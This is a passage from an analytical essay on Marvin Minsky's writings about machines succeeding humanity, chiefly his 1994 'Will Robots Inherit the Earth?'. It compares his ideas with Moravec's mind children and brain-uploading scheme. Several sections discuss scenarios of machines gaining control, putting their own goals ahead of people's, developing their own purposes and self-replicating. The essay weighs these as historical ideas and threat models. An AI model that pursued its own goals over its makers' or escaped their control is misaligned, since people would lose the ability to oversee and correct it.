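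Minsky expected all this to take "a long time". The obstacle was common sense, which his students had found much harder to program than adult expertise. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that earned an A on an MIT calculus exam with only about a hundred facts, but robots could not reliably stack children's blocks until around 1970.

The essay's last question about the future is whether people should build machines "better" than themselves. Minsky put the word in quotation marks and didn't define it. "We're lucky that we have to leave that choice to future generations," he wrote, and he was sure that they would not build such machines without good reasons. He treated machine succession, or at least its first step, as something people could decline. This is close to his 1966 remark about whether people would want to keep control, but it assumes that somebody will be able to decide. If several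 countries or companies are racing one another, as in the *Life* argument about the Russians, the first to build such a machine makes the choice for everyone.

### How little the book says about succession

*The Society of Mind* barely discusses machines superseding humans, and none of its 270 section titles refers to the idea. Minsky wrote that researchers were still far from building machines that do all the things people do, and that nobody had any idea what machines might become. He compared people who judge machines by present examples to a visitor from Mars who, a billion years ago, judged life on Earth from clumps of cells. The comparison suggests that future machines will far surpass those of 1986, but not that they will surpass people.

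Minsky was thinking about the subject. The MIT copy of his afterword to *True Names* is titled as a "Society of Mind" version, so he may have considered using it in the book. If so, he did not give the warnings their own section.

The theory nevertheless removes one objection to the case for succession, that machines lack some special ingredient, because on Minsky's account people don't have one either. It also makes a sudden leap in machine intelligence less plausible. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote about human intelligence, which he said stems from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". If intelligence consists of thousands of different skills, a program that discovers how to improve one of them doesn't thereby improve the others. In 1966, he had expected a rapid process to begin once a program could improve itself.

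The 1982 essay contains a reply to this. Minsky suggested there that a child who happens to take an interest in how it learns could get better at learning, and that this could lead to "exponential learning growth". A machine that improved the agents responsible for learning would speed up its progress in every other skill. Progress would be fast if those agents are few enough to improve quickly, and slow if they are as numerous and tangled as the rest of common sense. Minsky did not settle which is the case in either work.

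The *Life* article had also given no reason to welcome the replacement of human brains by something better. Minsky came closest to giving one in the chapter that includes "Are People Machines?", which he opened with a quotation from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov saying that it is "the nature of the mind that makes individuals kin" and that differences in shape or material are trivial. Anyone who agrees has grounds for counting an intelligent machine as a relative, though Minsky didn't argue for this in the chapter.

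## The 1994 essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?"

Minsky gave his fullest account of machines superseding humans in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American* in October 1994. Minsky (1994) began with Benjamin Franklin's proverb about being healthy, wealthy and wise, then discussed why people age and how they might avoid it. He turned to robots only after arguing that people would one day replace their own bodies and brains, and his answer to the title's question depends on that argument.

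The essay exists in two versions that make the same argument, but a few differences in wording affect the meaning. MIT hosts Minsky's own copy, labeled "with some minor revisions" and last modified in January 1997. The printed article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, is available in an online transcription that includes the picture captions.

### Why people wear out

Minsky took his figures on life span from Roy Walford, a pathologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. The average person lived about 22 years in ancient Rome, about 50 in developed countries in 1900, and about 75 in 1994. But in every period, the longest lives ended near 115 years. Medicine had helped more people approach that limit but had not raised it.

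Minsky attributed the limits on human lifespan to natural selection, which spreads the genes of whoever leaves the most descendants. Descendants multiply with every generation, so reproducing early matters a great deal. If everyone has two children, a line that reproduces at 20 will have 64 members in its newest generation after 120 years, while a line that waits until 30 will have 16. A gene that keeps people healthy at 90 would not change either number. Minsky added that long life might even be a disadvantage, because living parents compete with their young. His example was the Mediterranean octopus, which stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland.

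Humans live almost twice as long as their primate relatives. Minsky suggested that this is because helpless human infants need grandparents as well as parents to teach them how to survive. He thought that perhaps a hundred or so genes account for the difference, but warned that changing another hundred might not add another century of life.

Even if every disease were cured, the body would still suffer random damage. Computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them regularly, but no animal has a catalogue of which cells belong where. Minsky argued that evolution could not produce one, because correcting every error would stop mutation and leave a species unable to adapt. This argument is weak because a body could in principle correct errors in its heart and brain while still allowing mutations in its eggs and sperm. But his earlier point, that selection does little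 to maintain animals that have finished raising their young, is enough for his purpose.

### From spare hearts to spare brains

Surgeons were already replacing some worn-out organs, and Minsky expected them to learn to replace the rest. He called hearts "merely clever pumps" and compared muscles and bones to motors and beams. Any pump that moves blood properly can replace a heart, but a person who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity.

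Minsky thought surgeons might still renew a brain in parts, using fetal cells grown in a laboratory. The new tissue would contain none of the lost knowledge, but he expected the loss to be small because a brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places and in different forms. The older parts could then retrain the new ones.

Minsky also wanted to improve the brain, because he suspected that people reach its limits before their bodies wear out. He doubted that Einstein was a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes, or that any recent playwright had surpassed Shakespeare or Euripides. These comparisons are poor evidence that human wisdom has stopped growing, because science accumulates what individuals discover. A physicist of 1994 knew far more than Newton without having a better brain. Minsky's stronger reason was that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as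 fast as other people, so extra years alone would not take anyone very far.

Minsky expected researchers to extend each part of the brain as soon as they understood it. They would connect the new devices through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves. Eventually they would find ways to replace every part of the body and brain. He wrote that people would, "needless to say," be making themselves into machines.

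Each step looks like ordinary medicine or a modest improvement on it, and there is no obvious place to stop. Someone who accepts an artificial heart has little reason to refuse an artificial memory when his own fails. But completing the series doesn't prove that the same person has survived. Minsky objected to a brain transplant because it would destroy the patient's knowledge, so a series of replacements preserves the patient only if each new part retains the knowledge stored in the old one.

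### A copy without every detail

The brain stores much of its knowledge in synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells influence one another. Minsky estimated that it has around a hundred trillion of them. To replace a brain, engineers would need to know how each synapse relates the two cells it joins, and how it responds to nearby hormones, electric fields and other influences.

Minsky thought that someone copying a brain could ignore most of its detail. He argued that brains would not work if every detail mattered. Each living system has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in the smaller systems it depends on. A copy would therefore only have to reproduce enough of each part's function to have the same important effects on other parts. An engineer can likewise replace a valve in a radio with a transistor, provided the rest of the circuit receives the right signals.

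The argument is good evidence that a copy could work as a brain, but weaker evidence that it would be the same person's brain. Natural selection would have favored brains that keep seeing, moving and learning despite small faults, but a species' survival doesn't depend on one man remembering his mother's voice. That memory might lie in details that a brain can do without. Minsky could reply that storing knowledge in several places protects memories too, though he claimed only that this was probable.

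Moravec's article *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes a way to test the copy during the operation. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The surgeon compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue and adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly. The patient can then press a button to let the program take over from that layer, and release it to switch back. If he notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and goes on to the next. Once the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient opens his eyes in a new one.

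Minsky's essay moves from replacing parts of a brain to building a copy of a whole one, but these would have different results for the patient. He described no operation like Moravec's, in which only one patient exists at any time. If engineers build a complete copy separately, the original person remains and will still die at 115 or earlier.

### Building it atom by atom

Engineers could never assemble a trillion parts one at a time, so Minsky proposed using a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second. He correctly wrote that this would take "minutes", since the machines would make a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. If each of a brain's hundred trillion synapses needed its own part, the same machines would take about 28 hours. Even then, the lack of the necessary knowledge would be a far greater obstacle than the time.

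The machines would depend on nanotechnology, by which Minsky meant building materials and machinery by placing each atom and molecule exactly where the maker wants it. In 1994, makers of very small circuits could not control the width of their wires well enough to predict how the wires would behave. With every atom in place, the wires would be identical, and Minsky expected this to lead to computers the size of a synapse. His reading list includes *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee he had chaired.

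To get enough machines, Minsky imagined one that could copy itself in a week. There would be two after one week, four after two, and 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, after 30 weeks, so his figure of a billion in less than a year is correct. The calculation assumes that every copy immediately starts making more copies and that none runs out of material or energy. He suggested that the machines could make solar collectors to power themselves, and that people could grow fields of tiny factories much as they grow trees.

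In the printed article, a caption under a picture of a tiny motor gives a much faster rate, predicting factories that could copy themselves "in mere minutes". At ten minutes a copy, the first billion would take five hours. An editor may have written the caption, but a magazine reader would have seen both rates. A mistake would be much less dangerous at the slower rate, because people would have seven months to notice it instead of a few hours.

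### Two bits a second, and a million times faster

Minsky next asked how much a replacement brain would have to hold. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and then took memory tests. Nobody learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long, a bit being the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. Minsky worked out what this would come to over a very long life:

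- Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, which gives 86,400 bits a day.
- A year of such days gives about 31.5 million bits.
- A hundred years gives about 3.15 billion bits.

Minsky's figure of about three billion bits is right, and it was less than a compact disc held at the time. He also calculated that Shakespeare's complete works, at 130 million bits, would take at least four years to memorize. That follows from his figures, since 130 million bits at 86,400 bits a day would take about 1,505 days. But the 130 million looks too high. Shakespeare wrote roughly 900,000 words, and ordinary computer text uses about 50 bits a word, so the works would come to 45 million bits and take about a year and a half to memorize.

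None of this affects his main point that a person's reproducible memories, at about three billion bits, are tiny compared with the brain's hundred trillion synapses. There are more than 30,000 synapses for every bit. Minsky expected nanotechnology to fit that many bits into something the size of a pea. The figure covers only what people can report in a test, though, and he admitted that no one had a well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing, so those bits might capture little of what a person knew how to do.

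Minsky thought people could design minds to think a million times faster than their own, because events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. He compared half a minute for such a mind to "one of our years" and an hour to a human lifetime. At that speed, half a minute would equal about 347 days of human thinking, and an hour about 114 years.

The arithmetic is right, but fast chips alone would not make a fast mind, because a brain uses an enormous number of slow parts at once. Moravec estimated that a computer would need to carry out 10 trillion instructions a second to do a brain's work, 10,000 times what the fastest commercial supercomputer of the late 1980s could manage. Running a million times faster than a brain would take a million times that rate. Minsky could answer that computers the size of synapses would supply this power, so his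 claim about speed depends on his forecast about nanotechnology.

He also rejected the view that such beings could never think because they would lack some essential ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. He wrote that every philosopher's proof of this assumes what it sets out to prove, a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He named none of these proofs, so readers cannot check his claim. He had argued in *The Society of Mind* that thought needs no such ingredient. In 1994 he said that anyone who watched a machine switch to a new approach whenever it got stuck would think it was conscious. But such a machine might still feel nothing. If so, a person who moved into one would have died, and an Earth full of them would have no one to inherit it.

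### "Mind children"

Minsky asked whether machines would replace people before he explained how to build new brains. He answered that it makes little sense to think "in terms of 'us' and 'them'", and that he preferred the attitude of Hans Moravec, who saw future intelligent machines as people's own "mind-children". Most of Minsky's case for welcoming machine succession depends on this short passage.

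"Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" combines two incompatible ideas. If Minsky replaced his brain piece by piece and survived, the resulting machine would be Minsky, so the distinction between "us" and "them" would not apply. A child, however, is a separate person who can inherit from a parent. By calling the machines children, Minsky brought back the distinction he had just dismissed.

He moved between the two ideas again when he wrote about speed. One sentence was about "replacement bodies and brains" for existing people, and two sentences later he wrote about designing mind-children. Near the end he asked how many mind-children people should produce, a question that makes sense only for new beings. The printed article also had a picture of Cog, a robot under construction at MIT. Cog was not an extension of any living person, and its makers hoped it would learn to recognize faces and follow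 objects as a baby does.

A woman who is 70 when these machines arrive may live for centuries if she can replace her failing brain, but if engineers only build new minds, she will die at about the usual age, however well those minds do. Minsky's phrase describes both outcomes as the work of humanity's children.

Moravec had distinguished having mind children from surviving personally in the article that describes the brain operation. He called the prospect of being "grandly upstaged" by "our artificial progeny" disappointing, and asked whether "you and I, personally" could share in the new world. His answer was the operation, which he would not have needed if having mind children were already a way of surviving.

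Moravec sometimes wrote about humanity's machine children much more harshly than Minsky did. In 1987 he had written that people could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants, an idea that Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of*, follows through to today's technology leaders. But *Mind Children*, in passages collected by organism.earth, describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and human DNA that has lost the evolutionary race. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of Moravec's ideas, the book compares people to aged parents who live off their children's work for a while and then quietly fade away. Minsky borrowed the idea of kinship with the machines but didn't describe them usurping people or people fading away.

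Moravec, now 77, recently told *New York* magazine that his forecast of human-level machines by 2028 was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). Huxiu writes that he still regards replacement by machines as a natural change of generations and doesn't consider it evil. But he concedes that it could end in a conflict like that of Oedipus, who killed his father, so even in his view the comparison with children doesn't assure a peaceful handover.

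People still confuse uploading themselves with having children. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) retells the story of a researcher who attended a Silicon Valley dinner for people working in AI. As the researcher paraphrased him, the host marvelled that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead. But uploading would at best keep the guests alive, without giving them children.

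### People who stay as they are

Minsky wrote almost nothing about people who are not copied or extended, beyond saying that most people would fear change while others would want to escape their limitations. By his figures, a five-second reply from an ordinary person would seem to take almost two months to a mind running a million times faster. That difference would make it hard for the two to hold a conversation, and harder still to govern a country together.

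Moravec (1994) had offered an answer five months earlier in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. He predicted that robots would take over nearly all productive work, leaving owners with the money and everyone else without an income. He expected voters to respond by taxing robot companies and lowering the retirement age "towards birth", until most people lived on a pension. Robots would not be able to vote, and the companies' software would include protective laws so that the companies would not want to cheat people.

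People who wanted to become much more powerful than humans would have to leave Earth. They would give up their legal standing, vote and pension in return for a payment large enough to set up a home in space. In this version, robots would inherit the solar system and Earth would be "reserved for the meek", meaning unaltered people.

The plan's main weakness is that the protectors may not keep up with the threat. Moravec expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". He also expected the protective laws to lose their force in companies that outlived their earthly owners and rewrote themselves. He suggested that the remaining companies could take on planetary defence, but they would be slower and more heavily taxed than their opponents. Even people who left Earth might be in trouble if they waited too long, because he thought established beings in space were likely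 to "eat" those who fell behind and reuse their materials and useful thoughts.

Minsky used Moravec's phrase but proposed no pension, law or place to live for people who remained as they were. He remarked that wealth would be easy to attain, but that would help these people only if they owned some of it or had a claim on those who did.

### A matter of degree

Minsky's best reply is that extending a person and building a new one differ only in degree. He had argued in *The Society of Mind* that sameness comes in degrees, and the 1994 essay adds a case between extending a person and building a new one. He asked readers to imagine a scheme that could review his mind and theirs, then compile a merged mind from the shared experience. The merged mind would not be the same person as Minsky or the reader, but it would not be entirely new to them.

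Moravec's account of life after the operation supports the same reply. A person who speeds up his thinking a thousandfold would first have to reduce his capacity for boredom and then enlarge his memory. Later he would exchange memories with others until he remembered mostly other people's experiences. After a few centuries, he might have less in common with the patient on the operating table than a daughter has with her mother. If he still counts as the patient, Minsky could ask why a new mind with the same knowledge and affections should not count almost as much.

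This reply does weaken the distinction, because anyone who wants to survive as a much greater being has to accept that much of what survives will be different. But a difference of degree can still be large. The woman of 70 has good reason to care whether she wakes up after the operation, even if no exact line separates waking as herself from leaving a successor.

The reply also offers little to people who leave no copy and contribute to no merged mind. Minsky could say that they would share in the future as a childless teacher does, through what others learned from them. Many people already accept this, partly because human children take about 20 years to grow up and need the same air and food as their parents. Minsky's mind-children could do 20 years of thinking in about ten minutes and would need none of the things that keep people alive.

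### Who should design the minds

Minsky wrote that his article was relevant to people's rights to have children, to change their genes and to die if they wished, and that no popular ethical system could meet the challenges people already faced. He asked how many people should live on Earth and what sorts of people they should be. Parents conceive children by chance, he wrote, but someday people might "compose" them by design, and minds built from scratch would not have to start out as ignorant as babies. He asked what mind-children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should decide their attributes.

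Minsky answered none of these questions, and he left out the most important one, which is what the mind-children should want. "Attributes" could include their wants, but the only attribute he discussed was knowledge. A new mind that knew everything about people but didn't care about them would be a poor heir. Ten years earlier, he had thought a careless accident in their design was enough to make powerful machines put their own goals first.

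The essay does mention goals elsewhere. Minsky wrote that people could begin to design systems based on "unnatural selection", which could follow explicit plans and pass on characteristics acquired during life. He said biologists had taken a century to discard such ideas about natural evolution and might now have to change the rules. He had claimed a similar advantage for machines in *Playboy* in 1969. In the essay he extended it to people and their descendants, but he did not say whose plans the process would follow.

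Moravec doubted that planning would ever replace the older kind of selection. He thought even very intelligent beings would see the future only dimly, and those that made too many mistakes would perish. If so, designers could give mind-children good intentions and competition might still favour others without them. Moravec hoped that a reputation for decency would be an advantage among beings that live very long and remember everyone they deal with. That would give them a reason to treat one another well, but a weaker reason to treat people well, since people would have little to trade.

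Minsky also argued that traditional ethics gives too much weight to individuals. He wanted to consider the rights of larger entities, such as cultures and sciences, and he was wary of any that became "locked into forms that resist all further growth". His wariness makes it harder to guarantee anything about the mind-children. A designer who wants them to keep caring about people must fix that part of their character against change, and the more firmly he fixes it, the closer they come to the sort of mind Minsky distrusted. Minsky offered no compromise, but Moravec proposed one in which each mind has a design that changes often and a constitution that hardly ever changes.

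### What his audiences thought

Before writing the article, Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups. At least three quarters of the people in them seemed to feel that human life was already too long. They asked whether living 500 years would be boring, and what someone would do after outliving all his friends. Minsky's scientist friends said they had enough problems to solve to fill many centuries.

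In the MIT copy, Minsky calls these exercises "informal polls" and gives the proportion as a share of the audience. The printed article refers only to "individuals with whom I spoke". Neither version gives the number of people, who they were or the question he asked them, so the figure is anecdotal. People who say at a lecture that they wouldn't want 500 years might also choose differently if the alternative were dying next month. Minsky made clear that he meant centuries of perfect health, but he didn't say whether the audiences understood this when they answered.

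Minsky suspected that people who did not want much longer lives "secretly feared that they did not deserve to live so long". They had given him other reasons, including boredom and the loss of friends, which are serious ones. He took one objection more seriously, that the old must die because the young are needed to clear away worn-out ideas. He replied that if people are near their intellectual limits, new generations of the same kind will not get much further either. That is a reason to build better minds, but they need not be improved versions of the old ones. New mind-children could bring both fresh ideas and greater capacity, so the argument does not support keeping Minsky's generation alive.

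Minsky then asked whether people who were resigned to dying might be dangerous, since they had little to lose. By his own estimate, at least three quarters of his audiences did not want to live for centuries. They were the only people he suggested might be dangerous in 1994, whereas in the 1984 afterword he had located the danger in machines that grant wishes and in their careless makers.

### Control and self-copying machines

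Minsky addressed the loss of control in only one remark, about nanotechnology. After describing the fields of tiny factories, he warned readers of the printed article to "maintain control" over anything that can reproduce, including human beings. In the MIT copy, he told them only to "take care when dealing with" such things.

The two texts alone don't settle whether Minsky later softened the warning by removing the word "control" or somebody strengthened it for print by adding the word. The label about minor revisions suggests that the MIT copy came later. However, the MIT copy gives the same two passages about genes twice, almost word for word, as an uncorrected draft might, while the printed article has each of them once. The MIT copy may therefore preserve wording from before the magazine's editing.

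In either wording, the danger comes from machines multiplying. If one machine copies itself and the number doubles every week, there will be about a billion after 30 weeks and a trillion after 40, unless somebody stops them or they run out of material. They don't have to be intelligent to cause a disaster. The remark doesn't cover the danger Minsky had described in *Life* and in the 1984 afterword, of a clever machine with the wrong goal. A single such machine could do great harm without copying itself.

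Moravec acknowledged that danger in his 1991 article *The Universal Robot*, where he wrote that the side effects of robot slaves would probably dominate the story, "as in fables". In his account, the robots would make more and more of their own decisions and develop their own purposes while becoming indispensable.

Minsky's rejection of "us" and "them" may explain why he left out the problem of losing control of machines. If people become the machines, nobody is left outside to lose control, and the problem becomes one of governing oneself. This would be a fair answer if every powerful machine were an extended person, but the essay also proposes building new minds, and a new mind a million times faster than its makers is what he had feared.

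### Two answers to the title

Scientific American published *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* in 1994 with a subtitle that begins "Yes, as we engineer replacement bodies and brains using nanotechnology" and goes on to promise longer lives, greater wisdom and capabilities "as yet unimagined". The robots in this answer are people with replacement bodies and brains.

Minsky ended the essay with a different answer from the one in its subtitle: "Will robots inherit the earth? Yes, but they will be our children." With "but", he conceded that the "yes" might sound like bad news, and he offered kinship as consolation. The subtitle needs no consolation because nobody is replaced in it. Heirs normally inherit when the owner dies, so the inheritance might be long delayed if people gained the option of immortality.

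The subtitle is probably an editor's work, since it doesn't appear in the MIT copy. It is still a fair summary of the essay's first half, and Minsky promised nearly the same things in his opening paragraph. The first half would lead readers to expect to live for centuries, but the last paragraph suggests instead that they would be remembered.

After answering the question in his title, Minsky wrote that people owe their minds to the lives and deaths of every creature that took part in evolution, and that "our job" is to make sure this work does not end in "meaningless waste". Calling it a job implies that people could fail at it, which is the closest the ending comes to a warning. He didn't define waste, but it would presumably include a future in which machines, however clever, had kept nothing people valued. If the machines had kept human knowledge and curiosity, the outcome would seem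 to pass his test, even if humans had died out without choosing to hand anything over.

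## How seriously Minsky meant his statements

Minsky made his five main statements about machines and people over 28 years. He wrote four of them himself, and the fifth is a reporter's account of what he said.

| Statement | Authored or reported | Form of succession | Danger named | Welcome expressed | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966, *Scientific American* | Authored | Machines surpass people, but he leaves open who would be in charge | People may be unable to keep control | None, though people might not want control | None |
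| 1970, *Life* | Reported | Machines gain control because people depend on them | Loss of control, with people surviving as "pets" at best | Machines could "rehumanize" man; "And why not?" | Three to eight years for a machine of average human intelligence, a forecast Minsky denied making |
| 1984, afterword to *True Names* | Authored | Machines put their goals ahead of people's | Careless design of self-improving programs | Curiosity about people living on as programs | None |
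| 1986, *The Society of Mind* | Authored | Hardly discussed, apart from a thought experiment in which chips replace brain cells | None in any detail | Pride in being "wonderful machines" | None |
| 1994, *Scientific American* | Authored | People become machines, and mind children inherit | Things that copy themselves | Longer lives, greater wisdom, "our children" | None for succession, but "decades" for machines that could build a brain |

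Minsky did not claim in any of the five statements that people have a quality machines must always lack. He also gave no date for machines overtaking people in the texts he wrote himself.

Minsky's warnings and his welcome varied in strength, but he did not move steadily from fear to hope. He warned most strongly in 1984 and hardly at all in 1986, and in 1994 his only warning was a remark about self-copying machines. He was most welcoming in 1994, but his "And why not?" dates from 1970. The occasion probably explains some of this variation. He wrote his gloomiest text for a novella about a program that escapes its makers, and his most hopeful one for an article about ageing. Even if his opinions had not changed, he might well have stressed different parts of them in those two places.

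### What he repeated

A former associate of Minsky's advised the journalist John Horgan to use only what Minsky would say three times. The rule also works well for Minsky's publications.

The claim that machines would exceed people passes the test easily, since Minsky made it in 1961, 1966, 1982 and 1994. The worry about control passes more narrowly. He raised it at the end of the 1966 essay, doubted in 1982 whether it was wise to give machines insight into themselves, and wrote of the "ultimate risk" in 1984. He was apparently still raising it around 1990 in private conversation, where he had no magazine readers to shock. Muehlhauser quotes Eric Drexler as saying that Minsky's remark about a chess machine "sharpened my understanding" of the considerations involved. The line about pets and the arguments about the Russians and about cutting off a country's food supply fail the test because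 they appear only in *Life*.

The three versions of the 1984 afterword count as one statement, but their history bears on how seriously Minsky meant it. When he revised the text considerably for the web, he left the warnings much as they were, though he could have cut them as decoration for a science-fiction story.

The reasons Minsky gave for his claims are better evidence that he was serious than the fact that he repeated them, since people also repeat jokes. In 1966 he explained how a program could improve itself, and in 1984 he explained why people would be tempted to build such a program despite the risk.

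### John Horgan's visit

*Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026) describes how Minsky reacted to Horgan's dislike of his ideas when they met at MIT in May 1993, 17 months before the essay about "our children" appeared. Horgan asked what frontiers would remain if scientists ever reached a final theory of the mind. Minsky growled and called the worry that scientists would run out of things to do "pitiful". He said humans might be near their cognitive limits but would soon build machines that could surpass them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words."

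The accusation follows from Minsky's theory. If a mind is a process and what it is made of doesn't matter, then someone who values a discovery less because a machine made it is ranking minds by their bodies. But Horgan had not claimed that machine science would be worse. He may have meant that people would no longer make the discoveries, which someone can regret without looking down on machines. A mathematician who hopes to prove a theorem herself is disappointed when a colleague proves it first, whatever she thinks of the colleague.

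Minsky did not back down. He said the important thing was "to grow" and not to stay in "our own present stupid state", and he called people "dressed up chimpanzees". He had now made much the same point three times, which was close to what the former associate had asked for.

The next sentence is Horgan's paraphrase, and it has changed. In the version Horgan published in 2016, the human task is to evolve and to create smarter beings. The 2026 version mentions only creating them. A reader of the later text could conclude that Minsky wanted people to devote themselves to building their successors and had lost interest in people changing themselves, though he went on to talk eagerly about converting human minds into digital form.

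During the same visit, Minsky told Horgan that consciousness was a "trivial" issue he had already solved, and that programs such as LISP, a programming language, were "extremely conscious", much more so than people. The remark sounds like pure provocation, but he did not invent the argument behind it to tease Horgan, having made a similar one in a version of his 1982 essay. He regarded consciousness as a kind of short-term memory that keeps records, and LISP lets a user retrace its steps, whereas people have very little memory of their own mental processes. Many readers would reject this definition because it leaves out what being conscious feels like.

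Horgan also noticed that Minsky seemed to make up his answers on the spot, while most scientific celebrities answer from memory. Any single phrase is therefore a poor guide to his long-held beliefs. The ideas he kept returning to are better evidence, because he was apparently not reciting them.

Minsky had given less thought to what the machines would want. When Horgan asked what machine scientists might be interested in, Minsky suggested only that they might try to understand themselves as they evolved. He left the same question open in the 1994 essay.

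### Reductionist or romantic

Many people saw Minsky as a reductionist, someone who explains a thing as nothing more than its parts. Horgan thought this was partly a pose. He called Minsky a "scientific romantic", for whom the quest mattered more than the knowledge, and pointed to his passion for novelty and his horror of single-mindedness. Minsky had told him that liking something very much was "a kind of brain cancer", because one small part of the mind had learned to turn off all the others. He applied this to his own life as a musical prodigy who had given up playing. "I had to kill the musician at some point," he said, though he still composed now and then.

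Other interviews support Horgan's picture. MIT Technology Review's *What Marvin Minsky Still Means for AI* (2016) quotes Minsky on his choice of career. The problems of physics had seemed profound and solvable, but the problem of intelligence seemed "hopelessly profound", and he couldn't remember considering anything else worth doing. In *God, Artificial Intelligence and the Passing of Marvin Minsky*, he objects to the idea that a creator gave him his ability through a soul. He had worked for years to prove theorems nobody else had proved, and he found it "very demeaning" to hear that the credit belonged elsewhere. According to notes on the website Zhurnaly, he gave a speech in 1985 in which he made fun of people who dismissed artificial intelligence as just programs. He said a living thing is nothing but atoms in the same sense, and he called this way of talking "nothing buttery".

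Horgan's most dramatic evidence is less convincing. He took Minsky's doubts about ever feeling what Yo-Yo Ma feels to imply that minds are "irreducible and unknowable". But those doubts concern identity and don't limit what scientists can learn. In the same conversation, Minsky said that a sufficiently fine brain scanner, used for 1,000 years, would show exactly what happens whenever a person says "blue". He thought that minds were made of mindless parts but that no short list of laws would explain them. This is still a kind of reductionism, though he was more patient than the researchers who wanted such laws, whom he accused of "physics envy".

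The romantic picture makes Minsky seem more sincere, since he clearly cared about the quest. It may also explain why he wrote eagerly about building better minds but said little about the people who would have to live with them.

### Alcor and the Extropy Institute

Minsky publicly supported efforts to realize some of his hopes. He was on the scientific advisory board of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which practices cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He was also on the council of advisers of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, and he signed a 2004 open letter by scientists on cryonics.

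Cryonics fits the argument of the 1994 essay closely. If a person's identity consists of knowledge and processes in the brain, a well-preserved brain might hold them until engineers can repair or copy it. Supporting the idea could also have lost him some respect, because many scientists regard it as wishful thinking. But lending his name to a board takes much less commitment than arranging and paying for his own preservation. After Minsky died, Alcor would neither confirm nor deny that it had preserved him, so the best evidence of how confident he was in the idea is not public.

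These commitments support only his hope that people would become machines. Someone who wants doctors to revive him hopes to live on himself, perhaps because leaving heirs does not console him. His career is better evidence for his hope that machines would be humanity's children. He spent more than half a century trying to explain and build intelligence, and he trained many of the people who continued the work.

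### Warnings without a research programme

Minsky did much less about his fears. Darrach's article is the only source for the warnings Minsky said he had given the Pentagon, and Minsky rejected other quotations in it.

None of Minsky's five statements includes a method for controlling a machine smarter than its makers. He and Papert reportedly wanted people to solve the problem of control before relying on computers for vital systems, but it was not among the immediate goals they described to ARPA in 1970. As head of a laboratory, Minsky could presumably have assigned a student to work on it.

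The closest Minsky came to a safeguard was a passage on the brain in the 1994 essay. He wrote that higher-level systems supervise each part of the brain, keep track of its performance, and reformulate problems when necessary. He wanted to put similar societies of processes inside computers. Such a machine could recover when it got stuck, but the supervision would not catch a badly chosen goal that the machine was reaching without difficulty.

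In *The Turing Option* (1992), a novel Minsky wrote with Harry Harrison, a programmer named Brian discovers that an artificial mind, Robin, has failed to use its knowledge. Brian had forgotten to adjust its priorities, so it put its lowest-level goals first. The scene is about debugging, not succession, but the error resembles the "accident of careless design" in the 1984 afterword. The difference is that Brian finds the mistake at his console.

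The lack of research suggests that the danger interested Minsky less than the machines, but it doesn't prove that he was unconcerned. In 1984 nobody had a machine that was hard to control because of its intelligence, and he could reasonably have thought that such research would have to wait for one.

### Joseph Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and colleague of Minsky's at MIT, wanted a firm limit on what computers should be allowed to do. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* describes how he came to this view. In 1966 he demonstrated ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning people's typed remarks into questions. It did not understand what they wrote, and he hoped it would cool their enthusiasm for thinking machines. But some people sat at the terminal for hours, and a woman who had told the program that she was unhappy asked Weizenbaum to leave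 the room.

Weizenbaum called the circle around Minsky and Papert "the artificial intelligentsia", and his discussions with them grew heated. He set out his case in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He found the idea of a computer serving as a judge, therapist or teacher "a monstrous obscenity", and thought people had to draw a line between human and machine intelligence.

The two men were closer on vital decisions than this language suggests. Minsky, at least as Darrach reported him, also wanted to keep computers away from such decisions, but only until people had solved the problem of control. Weizenbaum would have objected to a computer judge even if it obeyed perfectly. He held that a computer can decide between alternatives, but only a human being can choose, drawing on insight and cultural wisdom. Minsky's theory in *The Society of Mind* is incompatible with this distinction,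 because it holds that human choices also come from mindless parts.

Weizenbaum's case didn't depend on winning that argument. He urged people to ask what computers ought to be allowed to do, and someone could accept Minsky's whole theory and still want people to be judged by other people. Minsky had no answer to this, and in 1982 he left the decision about building better minds to future generations.

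The quarrel is good evidence that Minsky was serious about machines matching the human mind. Weizenbaum argued with him in person and became "a heretic" at MIT over the book, which would be odd if Minsky had been joking. But Weizenbaum was mainly attacking the use of computers in human roles, so the quarrel is weaker evidence of how Minsky felt about machines inheriting the Earth.

### The last interviews

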